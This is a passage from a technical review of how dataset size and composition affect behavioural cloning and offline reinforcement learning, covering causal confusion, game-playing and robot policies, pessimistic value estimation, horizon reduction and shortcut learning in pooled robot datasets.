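and the score $c$ is simply $w_o-w_b$. Only the second term, from the steps where the obstacle and the light disagree, pushes $c$ up. Starting from zero with a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent on this average loss gives a score of 0.8 after 1,000 steps, 2.9 after 10,000 and 5.3 after 100,000. The probability of braking for a new obstacle rises from 69% to 95% and then to 99.5%. The weight on the light settles at about 1.1 while the weight on the obstacle keeps growing, so the light matters less and less.

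If obstacles and gaps lasted a hundred steps instead of ten, the same progress would take ten times as long, but the network would still end up with the causal policy. In the gauge example, however, the share of counterexamples determined the learner's final policy.

This calculation conflicts with the reported failure of the linear network. Its log loss has no bad local minima where gradient descent could get stuck, so I suspect the failure comes from some detail of the training, such as the step size or the order of the examples. The failure is therefore weak evidence that a network needs depth to find the causes. The finding that deeper networks learned faster doesn't depend on it.

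The toy problem would no longer be a favourable case if one stop in ten were a response to a siren, which none of the five inputs records. Ten stops would then include 19 steps with the light on and no obstacle, and the expert would brake on nine of them, all during the siren. The best prediction in $s_b$ would therefore be to brake with probability 9/19, or 47%, and a network that had learned the data perfectly would score only 0.75. More recordings would bring a network closer to 0.75, but neither more recordings nor extra layers would raise its score above that without worsening its fit.

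### Thousands of hours of play

For the full-scale experiment, Yue and colleagues collected more than 8,300 hours of skilled play from over 40 games, including *Quake*, *Minecraft* and several *Need for Speed* titles. At 20 frames per second, this is about 600 million image-action pairs. Their policy, Pixels2Play, is a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that takes the screen as input and outputs key presses and mouse movements in real time. The data is almost entirely human play, but less than 1% came from a procedure inspired by DAgger, in which a person took over when a trained policy got stuck.

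The policy also receives its own past actions, so it can learn to copy them. Leaving them out would prevent this, but Yue and colleagues found that the policy then behaved less like a person. People hold a key down for many frames, and a policy that knows which key is down can do the same. The researchers saw pronounced confusion when they had little data and when the main network predicted each key and mouse movement directly. A larger dataset and a separate small network for decoding the actions substantially reduced it.

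To study the effect of scale, they trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters on between 6% and 100% of a fixed set of about 500 million frames. For the largest model, the test loss with $D$ training frames followed

$$L(D) = 1.111 + \left(\frac{17}{D}\right)^{0.2336}.$$

Each doubling of the data shrinks the second term by about 15%. If the fitted curve continues to hold, the first term is a floor that more frames of the same kind would not lower. Neither term measures whether the policy uses the right causes.

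For that, they devised a second causality score. They take a recorded sequence, randomly replace some of its frames with frames from other scenes in the same game, and leave the past actions alone. If $o$ is the original sequence of images, $\tilde o$ the altered one and $a$ the sequence of actions, the score adds up

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f(o,a),\,f(\tilde o,a)\big)$$

over several points in each sequence and over a batch of sequences. $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A policy that merely repeats its last action makes the same prediction either way and scores zero.

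For each combination of model and dataset, the researchers scored the version with the lowest test loss. The score generally rose with model size and dataset size, but this trend broke down on the smallest dataset, which had 30 million frames.

### Reliance on the screen and reliance on causes

This score would detect a policy that ignores the screen, but not one that relies on the wrong part of it. The brake-light network from the start of this report would score well, because swapping the frames would switch the light on and off and so change the network's predictions. Likewise, wherever a game displays the player's speed or current weapon, a policy can infer the player's recent actions from the display, and this also counts as reliance on the image under this score.

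A more confident model also gets a higher score for the same behaviour. Suppose two models ignore past actions and decide only by the image. The first gives moving forward a 90% probability on one frame and 10% on the replacement frame, while the second gives it 60% and 40%. Their divergences are 1.76 and 0.08. Larger models with more data probably make sharper predictions, so some of the rise could come from confidence. Altering the past actions while keeping the frames, and comparing the two effects, would help separate these explanations.

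Yue and colleagues report that the score kept rising during training even after a model had begun to overfit. At some points in training, the 600-million-parameter model scored higher with 30 million frames than with 500 million. They conclude that reliance on images and generalisation do not always go together.

Actual play would be better evidence. The next table gives results in two simple games that Yue and colleagues built, for models trained on the full dataset. Each figure is an average over 16 runs, followed by its standard deviation.

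| Parameters | Layers | Hovercraft lap, seconds (lower is better) | Shooting game, hits minus hits taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 10 | 41.1 ± 8.8 | 25.3 ± 6.5 |
| 300 million | 20 | 41.7 ± 8.2 | 25.1 ± 5.6 |
| 600 million | 9 | 38.1 ± 4.2 | 26.5 ± 10.4 |
| 1.2 billion | 22 | 36.8 ± 2.9 | 26.6 ± 3.7 |

The largest model finished its laps a little faster and more consistently, but chance could easily explain the differences in the shooting game. In commercial games, evaluators who didn't know which model they were watching preferred the largest one. These comparisons vary model size, not the amount of data, so they don't show that more recordings improved play. They also don't isolate the effect of depth, since the 600-million-parameter model has fewer than half as many layers as the 300-million-parameter one.

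Yue and colleagues compared play with and without extra data. They trained a network to guess the actions in unlabelled gameplay videos, which gave them a dataset about ten times as large as the original. They trained a 600-million-parameter policy on this dataset and then on the human-labelled recordings. Its test loss was substantially lower than that of a policy trained only on the labelled recordings, but evaluators did not significantly prefer it. Both policies had a lap time of 38 seconds, and the policy with extra data had a shooting score of 24, compared with 26.5 for the other. They suspect that the policy had learned movements from unrelated videos that looked odd in the games they tested.

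They also had to fix a mismatch between training and live play that more recordings would have reproduced. Their software compressed the training videos, but the policy saw uncompressed frames in live play. Training and live play also used different functions to shrink the images, though the results looked identical to a person. The policies had good training metrics but played badly. Using the same function in both places and randomly distorting the training images narrowed the gap.

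Another failure occurred in a *Quake* maze where the player has to press three red buttons to open a door. The models consistently missed at least one. Pressing a button takes up a tiny part of a recording, so a policy that leaves it out still predicts almost every frame correctly. Success rates rose substantially when the researchers gave the policy the instruction "press the red button", which added a variable to what the policy could observe without changing the recordings.

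It is unclear whether the causes fit the data best in real games, as they do in the toy problem. A player can hear footsteps and remember a plan made a minute ago, while the policy gets a picture of 192 by 192 pixels, no sound, and a history of 200 steps, or ten seconds. The player's past actions are evidence about the plan, so a policy that predicts well would keep using them even with unlimited recordings. The rise in the score in the game experiments is compatible with the network learning to see better, and also with a limit beyond which more data would stop reducing its reliance on past actions.

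The team that built Pixels2Play also designed the score, and its members compared the videos. The data, code and trained models are public, so other groups can check the results, but none appears to have replicated them yet.

### Copying bots in Atari games and NetHack

In an earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) trained models of different sizes to imitate an expert at eight Atari games, with about a billion recorded steps per game. As they increased computing power and divided it well between model size and data, the models' scores rose smoothly. In every game except Space Invaders, a model reached the expert's score.

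Held-out loss and score also improved together, whereas in de Haan and colleagues' experiments with Pong, the clone with the lower loss played worse. The results are compatible because de Haan and colleagues compared clones with different inputs, while Tuyls and colleagues gave all the clones in a game the same inputs. Tuyls and colleagues also didn't print the previous action on the screen or test Pong. Their result shows that cloning with enough data can succeed when the screen contains the information the expert uses.

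NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is much harder. Each game has a new random layout, and the player sees only part of it at a time. The expert in these studies is AutoAscend, a bot that follows hand-written rules. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, in *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023), trained clones on between 10 and 100,000 of the bot's games. The clones' scores levelled off at around 1,000, while the bot averaged about 8,500. A network with 99 million parameters did worse than one with 51 million. Piterbarg and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not close the gap, but they had limited each training run to 48 hours on a single graphics processor.

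Tuyls and colleagues extended the dataset from about 3 billion steps to 55 billion and used their scaling laws to choose the size of the network. Their best clone scored 7,784 playing the monk, one of the game's character roles, while the next-best method without practice in the game scored 4,504. The clone reached 45% of the expert's average for that role, which was 17,274. In the earlier study, which averaged over all the roles, the best clone without practice reached 15%.

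Even so, Tuyls and colleagues expect the trend to flatten well before the expert's score. One explanation they examine is that the clone lacks information the bot has. AutoAscend keeps track of what happened long ago, and lengthening the clones' memory to about 4,000 steps improved their predictions considerably. The bot also uses its inventory, which earlier datasets had usually left out, and adding it improved the predictions further. Both additions give the learner more of the expert's inputs, which extra games without them cannot do.

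Practice also helps. The best system that Tuyls and colleagues list combined cloning with reinforcement learning in the game and scored 10,588.

Researchers have since moved from single games to large collections, as in Pixels2Play and *NitroGen*. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) cloned a policy from 40,000 hours of public video covering more than 1,000 games, and built a benchmark for how well skills carry over between games. A policy could do well on this benchmark and still depend on its past actions, if this does little harm in the new games.

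### More rooms or more demonstrations

Robot experiments show more directly which kind of extra data helps. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) covers two tasks, pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. Researchers used hand-held grippers to record 120 human demonstrations of each task in each of 32 environments, using the same object throughout. They then trained policies on different numbers of environments and different fractions of the demonstrations, and tested each policy on a real robot in eight new environments, five times in each.

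Adding environments improved the results even when the number of demonstrations stayed the same. Adding demonstrations in the same environments helped only at first, and policies trained on half the demonstrations did about as well as those trained on all of them. The pattern was similar when the researchers varied the objects in a single environment. Policies trained on eight objects scored above 0.8 out of 1 on new objects, and those trained on 32 scored above 0.9.

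A simple calculation suggests why the number of environments matters so much. Suppose the bottle in one kitchen always stands on the side nearest the window. A robot could learn to reach towards the window, and more demonstrations in that kitchen would also fit this rule. Suppose there are 1,000 such rules, each with an even chance of working in any other kitchen. After recordings from eight kitchens, including the first, about eight rules would still fit everything the robot had seen. After 32 kitchens, the expected number would be below one millionth, whether the robot saw 10 demonstrations in each kitchen or 120.

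In the real experiments, performance improved more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of environments. Real rooms resemble one another, so an accidental rule that works in most of them can persist for a long time. The researchers didn't measure which features the robot relied on, so some of the improvement may have come from the robot handling unfamiliar lighting and backgrounds better. But the result fits Codevilla and colleagues' driving experiment, where all the extra hours came from one town.

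Based on this finding, the researchers planned to record 50 demonstrations in each of about 32 environments, using a different object in each. Four people followed this plan for one afternoon to collect data for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. The resulting policies succeeded about 90% of the time with new objects in new environments. Here too, the error on held-out recordings often did not predict how well a robot would do.

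### Recordings of someone running experiments

A fixed dataset can also teach a learner how to find out what causes what. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) tests this with policies that learn only by imitating recordings of an expert but can act freely once deployed. The expert experiments before pursuing a goal.

An expert might face a panel of switches and a lamp, with a different switch controlling the lamp in each episode. The expert tries the switches one at a time, sees which one works, and then uses it. A clone has to learn to try the switches and remember the results, because it can't predict the expert's actions by memorising a particular switch. It can then operate a panel wired in a way it has never seen.

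The imitators generalised in this way in the researchers' simulations. They discovered and used causal links that were absent from all the training data, and they could also experiment on new sets of variables. In a more complex visual environment, they learned to do this with the help of natural-language explanations. Language models trained only to predict text could also follow such a strategy when the prompt contained examples of experiments with explanations and reasoning.

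The recordings have to include the experiments and their results. In the example with the prize and the frog, the expert already knew which box to open, so a clone had no search to copy. The causal links also have to vary between episodes; otherwise the clone could predict the expert's later actions without using what the experiments revealed. The deployed policy must also be able to intervene safely and observe what happens, which rules out experiments such as testing a car's brakes when a pedestrian is in its path.

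Explanations helped even when two features always occurred together in the training data, as the cup and the bowl did in the earlier example. An explanation that mentions the cup shows the learner that the cup, rather than the bowl, is the relevant feature.

The researchers stress that passive learning is generally worse than active learning and that confounding remains a problem for it. They made simplifying assumptions in their environments and leave open whether the approach would work in practice without them. They expect models to develop more robust strategies if they also train by acting or with more sophisticated causal corrections.

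## Experiments with larger and differently composed offline datasets

Offline reinforcement learning can outperform the people whose actions were logged. But the action with the highest estimated value may be one that none of them took, in which case the log contains no data that could correct the estimate.

### Values for actions nobody took

Many offline methods estimate a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state. For each step in the log, they move the estimate towards

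$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

The log supplies the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, but the maximum runs over every possible action $a'$, and the network has to extrapolate for actions that nobody took in $s'$. Some of its estimates are too high and others too low. The maximum selects the high ones, and the update then passes them back to earlier states.

Suppose a certain kind of patient can be given any of ten treatments, but the doctors in the dataset only ever used two. The algorithm correctly values both at 0.6. The other eight are each worth 0.5, and the algorithm's estimates for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. At least one of those eight estimates is then above 0.6 about 95% of the time, and the highest averages 0.78. So the algorithm will usually recommend a worse treatment than the doctors chose and predict a better result.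 Researchers call this extrapolation error. A learner that could try the treatment would revise its estimate, but another ten years of records from the same doctors would only confirm the estimates for the two treatments they use.

The usual response is pessimism, assuming that actions with little evidence turn out badly. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) divides pessimistic methods into two families. Policy-constraint methods keep the learned policy close to the behaviour in the log, while conservative methods deliberately underestimate returns. A simple conservative method subtracts a penalty of about $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ from each estimate, where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the log contains that action in that state. A treatment with an estimated value of 0.6 and 10,000 records then counts as 0.59, while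 one with an estimated value of 0.9 and four records counts as 0.4.

The pessimistic algorithm will also pass over a rare treatment that really is better. A larger log fixes this only if it includes more patients who received that treatment.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

As a side effect, pessimism can also make a log useful even when its rewards are wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained a pessimistic algorithm on recordings of Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, after replacing the rewards. The robot is supposed to move forward quickly without falling. The new rewards were all zero in one version, random in another, and the true rewards with the sign reversed in a third. The resulting policies often did much better than the behaviour in the recordings and a clone of it, and in some cases they beat a policy trained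 on the true rewards. They also kept the robot upright for longer. Li and colleagues found the same effect with several algorithms on dozens of datasets.

The explanation is that each recording ends when the robot falls, so the log contains nothing about what comes next, and a pessimistic algorithm assumes the worst. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so the worst possible return is −100. If every reward in the log is zero, staying upright forever is worth 0, while falling after 50 steps is worth $-100\times 0.99^{50}\approx -61$, so the algorithm prefers to stay upright. It can still prefer hopping when the rewards are reversed and every hop is penalised. If good hopping originally earns 0.5 per step, the reversed rewards make hopping forever worth −50, but a fall after ten steps is worth about −95.

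Li and colleagues call this tendency the survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, in which it maximises the return according to the rewards it was given while staying among the states and actions in the log. Write $\Pi_{\tilde r}(\delta)$ for the policies that come within $\delta$ of solving this problem when the rewards are $\tilde r$, and $\mathcal R$ for the set of rewards under consideration. The log has a positive bias if

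$$\max_{\tilde r\in\mathcal R}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\tilde r}(\delta)}\big[V^{\pi^*}-V^{\pi}\big]\;\le\;\epsilon+O(\delta)$$

for a small $\epsilon$. Here $V$ is the true value from the start, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy. In other words, even the worst policy that solves the constrained problem with one of the wrong rewards is nearly as good as the best policy.

An expert's log has this property, because anyone who stays within it must act like the expert. But a log can have it even if the people who produced it weren't good at the task. Li and colleagues demonstrate this in a small grid world with a key to reach and lava to avoid. A recording stops early if the agent touches the lava, while an agent that reaches the key stays there, so the longest recordings are those that end at the key. A pessimistic algorithm reached the key with all three kinds of wrong reward. A clone failed because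 it copied the most common actions, including those that cut recordings short.

The timing of the cut-offs is a regularity in the data that helps a pessimistic learner but not a clone. More varied data can weaken this regularity. Suppose somebody adds long recordings of Hopper standing still. With reversed rewards, standing still now gives a higher return than hopping and is just as safe, so the algorithm will choose it. Li and colleagues point out that wider coverage raises the best performance an algorithm can reach with the true reward, but can also make the algorithm more sensitive to errors in the reward.

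They also warn that the bias may work against what the user wants, and that correct rewards will not help in that case. Suppose the grid-world recordings stopped as soon as the agent reached the key, without marking the task as complete. An agent that takes the key at step 20 earns a reward of about 0.8 after discounting, but the algorithm would assume the worst from then on and value this at −80. It would value wandering for a full 100-step recording at about −37, so it would avoid the key even though the reward for taking it is correct. Marking the task as complete at the end of a successful recording, with a value of zero from then on, would fix this.

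Medical records could have a similar problem if doctors stopped following up patients once they recovered. The longest records would then belong to the patients who stayed ill.

### Cloning and reinforcement learning on the same logs

If a log comes from experts, it isn't obvious that estimating values is worth the trouble. Kumar and colleagues compare upper bounds on how much each method loses relative to the best policy. They assume that the total reward in an episode is at most 1, as it is when the agent either succeeds or fails once. Let $|S|$ be the number of states, $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective length of the task, and $N$ the number of steps in the log. The quality of the log is measured by $C^*$, the smallest number such that no state–action pair is more than $C^*$ times as common under the best policy as in the log. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

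$$\underbrace{\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{|S|H}{N}}_{\text{cloning}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}}+\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}}_{\text{pessimistic offline learning}}.$$

The first term for cloning doesn't contain $N$. It is the performance lost to the demonstrators' own mistakes, which a clone reproduces more accurately as the log grows. The next table shows the bounds for 1,000 states and an effective length of 100 steps. $C^*$ is roughly 1.01 when 1% of the steps in the log are ones the best policy wouldn't take.

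| Steps in the log | $C^*$ | Cloning | Offline learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 1 million | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 100 million | 1 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 100 million | 1.01 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

These are guarantees, not predictions, so a clone of a slightly imperfect driver may do far better than 0.50. But they show which of the two methods benefits from a larger log. Kumar and colleagues prove that when the log is perfect, no offline algorithm can improve on cloning's rate without further assumptions, because all the remaining loss comes from states missing from the log.

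A log can be imperfect even if the expert never makes a mistake. For example, if a robot is deployed from different starting positions than those in the recordings, the log contains too little of the behaviour needed from the new positions, so $C^*$ rises above 1.

Kumar and colleagues also expect offline learning to do well when only a few states are critical. A robot crossing an open room can take many routes, but at a narrow doorway it needs a specific action. An offline learner can use rewards to learn that most actions in the room are good enough, whereas a clone is trained to reproduce whichever one the expert took. This advantage disappears on a path along a cliff, where every state is critical. Their proof for the case with few critical states assumes that every action appears many times in every state. This is rarely true of an expert's log, so the proof helps explain the idea but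 gives it only limited support.

Their experiments compared cloning with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method that deliberately learns low estimates of value. The table shows percentage success rates on three simulated multi-stage robot tasks. Tuning means adjusting the training by a procedure that uses only the log. The noisy log was the same size as the expert log but included failed attempts by a noisy version of the scripted expert.

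| Task | Cloning, expert log | CQL untuned, expert log | CQL tuned, expert log | CQL, noisy log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

Without tuning, CQL did no better than cloning overall. The composition of the log mattered most. Replacing some of the expert's successes with failures raised CQL's score on the last task from 23.5% to 85.7%. Failures show what happens off the expert's path and which actions to avoid. Cloning can't use them this way because it ignores rewards and would copy the failures too.

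Other tasks gave less clear results. In a medium-sized maze, tuned CQL scored 55.9% and cloning 53.2%, a difference well within the uncertainty. When the recordings had more varied starting positions, CQL rose to 67.0% and cloning only to 55.2%. On a door-opening task with data recorded from people, cloning scored 86.3% and CQL 79.1%.

For noisy logs, Kumar and colleagues also derive a bound that grows with $\sqrt H$, whereas the bound for cloning grows with $H$. But in the setting that gives this rate, the bound on the loss is of order $\sqrt H$, and no episode can lose more than 1. The experiments are therefore much better evidence in favor of noisy data than the theorem is.

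Cloning is the better choice if the log comes from a consistent expert, the conditions of use match those in the log, and most states require one particular action. Offline learning is better if the demonstrators made mistakes, the starting conditions vary, or the log includes failures and recoveries along with reliable rewards, but it also requires tuning.

### Adding weaker behaviour and other tasks

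Although failures can be useful, adding every available recording can make the result worse. Suppose a robot has a small log for opening drawers and a large one for stacking blocks. One can copy the stacking data into the drawer log and recompute the rewards based on whether each step opened a drawer. The result can be worse even though every added step is then correct.

One reason is that many offline methods stay close to the behaviour in the log. An algorithm might, for example, draw 32 actions from a model of that behaviour and take the one with the highest estimated value. If a good action makes up 10% of the logged actions in some state, the 32 draws include it 97% of the time. If the added recordings dilute it to 1%, they include it only 28% of the time. The log still contains the good action as many times as before, but the algorithm usually won't draw it, even if its value estimates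 are perfect. Dilution is worse still for a clone of the logged behaviour, which would take the good action only 1% of the time.

*Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tianhe Yu and colleagues, 2021) found that sharing all data between tasks can hurt, because it can widen the gap between the behaviour in the log and the policy the algorithm is trying to learn. Its method adds a step from another task only if a pessimistic estimate of the step's value for the new task compares well with the values of the steps already in the new task's data. It would probably admit steps from a stacking task in which the arm happens to move towards the drawer handle, but reject most of the others.

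In *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Scalise and colleagues (2025) keep the weaker data that filtering would discard and use it to guide the learner back to situations the expert knew. This addresses the case of the car that drifts half a metre to the right and sees a view missing from the expert's recordings. Cloning careless drivers would teach the car to drift, but because they often drift and then steer back, their recordings also show how to recover.

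Their method, RISE, needs no measured rewards. Every step in the expert's data gets a reward of 1, and every other step gets 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying among the expert's states forever has a value of 100. A state ten steps away from them has a value of $0.99^{10}\times 100\approx 90$, and one fifty steps away about 61, so the learned values favour the shortest way back. Nobody has to judge which parts of a bad recording were good. A careless driver's correction gets a high value because it leads to the expert's states.

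Joining pieces of different recordings in this way, known as stitching, is easy in theory. Huang and colleagues found that standard offline algorithms often failed at it when robot data was sparse. Two recordings of a moving arm almost never pass through exactly the same position, so there may be no shared state at which to join them. The value estimates were reasonably accurate for actions close to the recorded ones. The algorithms failed because the model of logged behaviour generated such a narrow range of actions in each state that it left out better ones nearby.

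RISE therefore widens that range. One way is to penalise the network's weights so that it responds similarly to similar states, which makes actions recorded in one state candidates in neighbouring states too. Another is to copy actions between nearby states in the training data. Huang and colleagues report that robots then succeeded from a considerably wider range of starting positions, both in simulated tabletop tasks and in furniture assembly on a real robot. The useful data included aimless play, failed attempts and recordings from other tasks.

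Allowing actions borrowed from neighbouring states relies on accurate value estimates near the data, so it partly undoes the protection that pessimism provides. If a small difference in position determines whether a grip holds or the part drops, such an action could be wrong.

### A thousand times more data

Coverage and pessimism leave open whether these algorithms improve with scale. To find out, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, created logs of up to a billion steps for four simulated robot tasks, where earlier studies had typically used about a million. In two of the tasks, a robot arm must solve a puzzle of 20 or 24 buttons, where pressing a button also changes its neighbours. In the third, it must rearrange eight cubes, and in the fourth, a humanoid robot must navigate a giant maze.

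The robots in the logs acted without knowing the test goals. They pressed random buttons, moved random cubes or walked to random places. The learner then had to reach goals given at test time. Park and colleagues made everything else as easy as they could by giving the algorithms exact positions instead of camera images and removing goals that might require generalising beyond the logs.

The next table gives average success rates in per cent at the end of training. The puzzle and cube results are for a billion steps, and the maze results are for 100 million.

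| Method | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Eight cubes | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| IQL | 19 | 12 | 0 | 17 |
| CRL | 19 | 12 | 0 | 76 |
| SAC+BC | 16 | 16 | 0 | 36 |
| SAC+BC with n-step returns | 71 | 36 | 0 | 91 |
| Cloning with subgoals | 5 | 4 | 27 | 27 |
| HIQL | 10 | 10 | 22 | 76 |
| SHARSA | 96 | 71 | 21 | 53 |
| Double SHARSA | 98 | 72 | 16 | 68 |

The first four rows show standard methods. IQL avoids extrapolation by estimating the best value among only the logged actions, and SAC+BC penalizes departures from them. CRL learns which states tend to follow which, without chaining estimates from step to step. The methods in the lower rows all shorten the task in some way.

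More data barely helped the standard methods on the puzzles. On the 20-button puzzle, SAC+BC scored 17% with a million steps, 19% with ten million, 19% with 100 million and 16% with a billion. These averages are near 20% because SAC+BC solved only one of the five test goals, however much data it had. IQL also solved only one, reaching the first goal 97% of the time and never reaching the other four.

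### Why the length of the task matters

Park and colleagues then tested possible explanations one by one. They ruled out the logs as the cause because the same methods generally improved with more data on versions of the tasks with two cubes or 16 buttons, whose logs came from the same scripts. Networks with up to 591 million parameters, 35 times the usual size, helped somewhat on some tasks but didn't solve the problem. Training for five times as long helped only in the maze. Transformers, larger batches, different learning rates and stronger regularisation didn't help consistently either.

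The remaining factor was the horizon, the number of steps between an action and its result. To isolate it, they built a combination lock with a row of up to 4,096 states. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of -1 for each step until it reaches the end. The log covers every state and both actions evenly, and there is no hidden variable or change between training and use.

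They compared ordinary Q-learning, which updates each estimate using the next state's estimate, with a version that adds 64 recorded rewards to the estimate for the state 64 steps later. Both methods matched their own training targets about equally well. But the estimates from ordinary Q-learning were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the end. Its success rate also fell faster as the lock got longer. A larger network or a lower learning rate gave little or no improvement.

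This happens because each target is itself an estimate. If every update adds a bias of 0.01 in the same direction, 4,096 successive updates add about 41, while 64 add 0.64. Early decisions have the least room for error. In the first state, the wrong action wastes only one step out of about 4,000, so even a small error in comparing the actions can reverse the choice.

This failure differs from the misleading gauge, where the training data rewarded reliance on the gauge and even a learner that fitted the data perfectly would have gone wrong. Here the data supports the right answer, and the fault lies in how the algorithm passes values from one state to another, so changing the algorithm is enough. SHARSA, the method Park and colleagues propose, solved the 20-button puzzle 95% of the time with ten million steps, while SAC+BC solved it 16% of the time with a hundred times as many. In Wang and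 colleagues' worst-case proof, errors also multiply from step to step, but the log lacks certain states, and no algorithm can make up for that efficiently.

SHARSA shortens the task both when choosing actions and when learning values. A high-level policy proposes subgoals, which are states to reach 25 steps ahead in the puzzles and 50 in the other tasks, and a low-level policy chooses the actions that lead there. Both policies are trained to imitate the behaviour in the log. At each decision, the high-level policy proposes 32 subgoals and the algorithm picks the one with the highest estimated value. It learns these values by adding the recorded rewards over a segment to the estimated value of the state at the end. The values are for continuing the log's own behaviour, so the algorithm never takes a maximum over actions nobody tried. Double SHARSA also chooses individual actions by proposing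 several and picking the one with the highest estimated value.

The segments still link up, so information about a distant goal can reach the first decision. This lets SHARSA avoid the loss that Nidadala and Guthi describe for learners trained only on isolated clips. But within a segment, it uses the recorded rewards as they are. If people in the log usually took 50 steps to cover a distance that needs 20, the sum of those rewards will include the detour. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the recorded behaviour is close to optimal over short stretches.

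None of the methods mastered all four tasks, and a larger dataset sometimes made SHARSA worse. With eight cubes, its score rose from 16% with ten million steps to 36% with 100 million, then fell to 21% with a billion. The best way to shorten a task also depended on the task. In the maze, SHARSA did worse than n-step returns alone, which shorten the chain of value estimates but leave the policy to choose individual actions.

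### What the newer results change

Kumar and colleagues concluded in 2022 that long tasks favour offline learning over cloning. Their conclusion comes partly from counting steps instead of trips. A log of $N$ steps contains roughly $N/H$ trips, so the term $|S|H/N$ is about $|S|$ divided by the number of trips, which doesn't depend on the length of the task. This agrees with the bound that Foster and colleagues proved for cloning in 2024. The loss from copying an imperfect expert, $(C^*-1)H/2$, still grows with length.

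The theorem for offline learning also assumes that the learner keeps a separate estimate for every state, which avoids the errors that accumulate when a neural network learns from its own estimates. Park and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2022 paper, found evidence that these errors keep standard offline methods far below the maximum on long tasks, even with a billion steps of data. Those methods still did at least as well as plain cloning on all four tasks.

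Another conclusion from 2022 was that improving the policy repeatedly works better than improving it once. In the earlier Atari experiments, CQL did better than a method that estimated the value of the logged behaviour and improved the policy once. SHARSA also estimates the value of the logged behaviour and chooses once among the proposals. Park and colleagues replaced this step with IQL, which is designed to estimate the value of better behaviour, but the results did not improve. This may be because subgoals already let SHARSA combine parts of different recordings, which was the main benefit of repeated improvement.

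RISE qualifies the finding that noisy data gives offline learning a large advantage. The failures in Kumar and colleagues' logs came from scripted robots and covered the relevant situations well. Huang and colleagues used sparser recordings, and standard offline learning often couldn't connect the failures to the expert's successes until the researchers widened the range of actions it considered.

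## What happens when large real datasets are pooled

Park and colleagues generated their billion steps by running scripts in a simulator. No single laboratory can record that much with real robots, so the largest real datasets pool data from several laboratories. Open X-Embodiment (OXE) combines more than a million episodes from groups that worked separately, each with its own robots, rooms and cameras. Developers use it to train generalist policies, which take a camera image and a written instruction and are meant to handle many tasks.

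### A million episodes in separate clusters

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three such policies in a simulator. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel, a task from the Bridge part of OXE, all three consistently went to pick up a coke can instead, a task that occurs only in another part, RT-1. Xing and colleagues conclude that the policies chose their task by how the scene looked and ignored the instruction.

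To find out why, they examined 27 sub-datasets of OXE that developers had selected for quality. They used pretrained networks to turn the first image of each episode into a list of numbers, then compared distances within and between sub-datasets. Images within a sub-dataset were far more alike than those in ordinary image collections. Even DROID, a recent sub-dataset whose creators aimed for variety, was several orders of magnitude less diverse than those collections on their measure. The sub-datasets also formed separate clusters, while the ordinary collections overlapped. Of the 182,158 distinct tasks in the instructions, only 165 occurred in more than one sub-dataset, and most sub-datasets had fewer than ten tasks.

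Some sub-datasets are also fragmented internally. In one from Berkeley, the background changed as people moved around the room, so particular tasks coincided with particular backgrounds. In Language Table, the lighting changed from time to time but independently of the task, which creates clusters but no shortcut.

Xing and colleagues argue that a shortage of data can't explain the failures, because developers typically train vision-language models on fewer than a million images and those models generalise well. This comparison is weak, since such models usually start from networks already trained on hundreds of millions of images. A thousand episodes at one table also vary much less than a thousand unrelated photographs. Xing and colleagues' argument about the structure of the pool is stronger.

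### How much a camera angle gives away

Let $u$ be something relevant to the task, such as the object the robot should pick up, and let $v$ be something irrelevant, such as the camera position. The entropy $H(u)$ is the average number of bits needed to specify $u$, so four equally common objects have an entropy of 2 bits. The mutual information $I(u,v)$ is the number of bits that one factor provides about the other. Xing and colleagues measure the correlation by

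$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)},$$

which is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

Suppose a pool consists of two equally large sub-datasets with no objects or camera positions in common, and that objects and cameras are independent within each. The camera position then reveals which sub-dataset an episode came from, which is one bit of information about the object. It reveals nothing more, so $I(u,v)=1$. Specifying an object in the pool takes one bit for the sub-dataset plus the average entropy within the two:

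$$H(u) = 1 + \frac{H(u_1)+H(u_2)}{2}.$$

The same holds for $v$. Let $C$ be the total of the four within-dataset entropies, two for the objects and two for the cameras. Then

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2}{2+C/2} = \frac{4}{C+4}.$$

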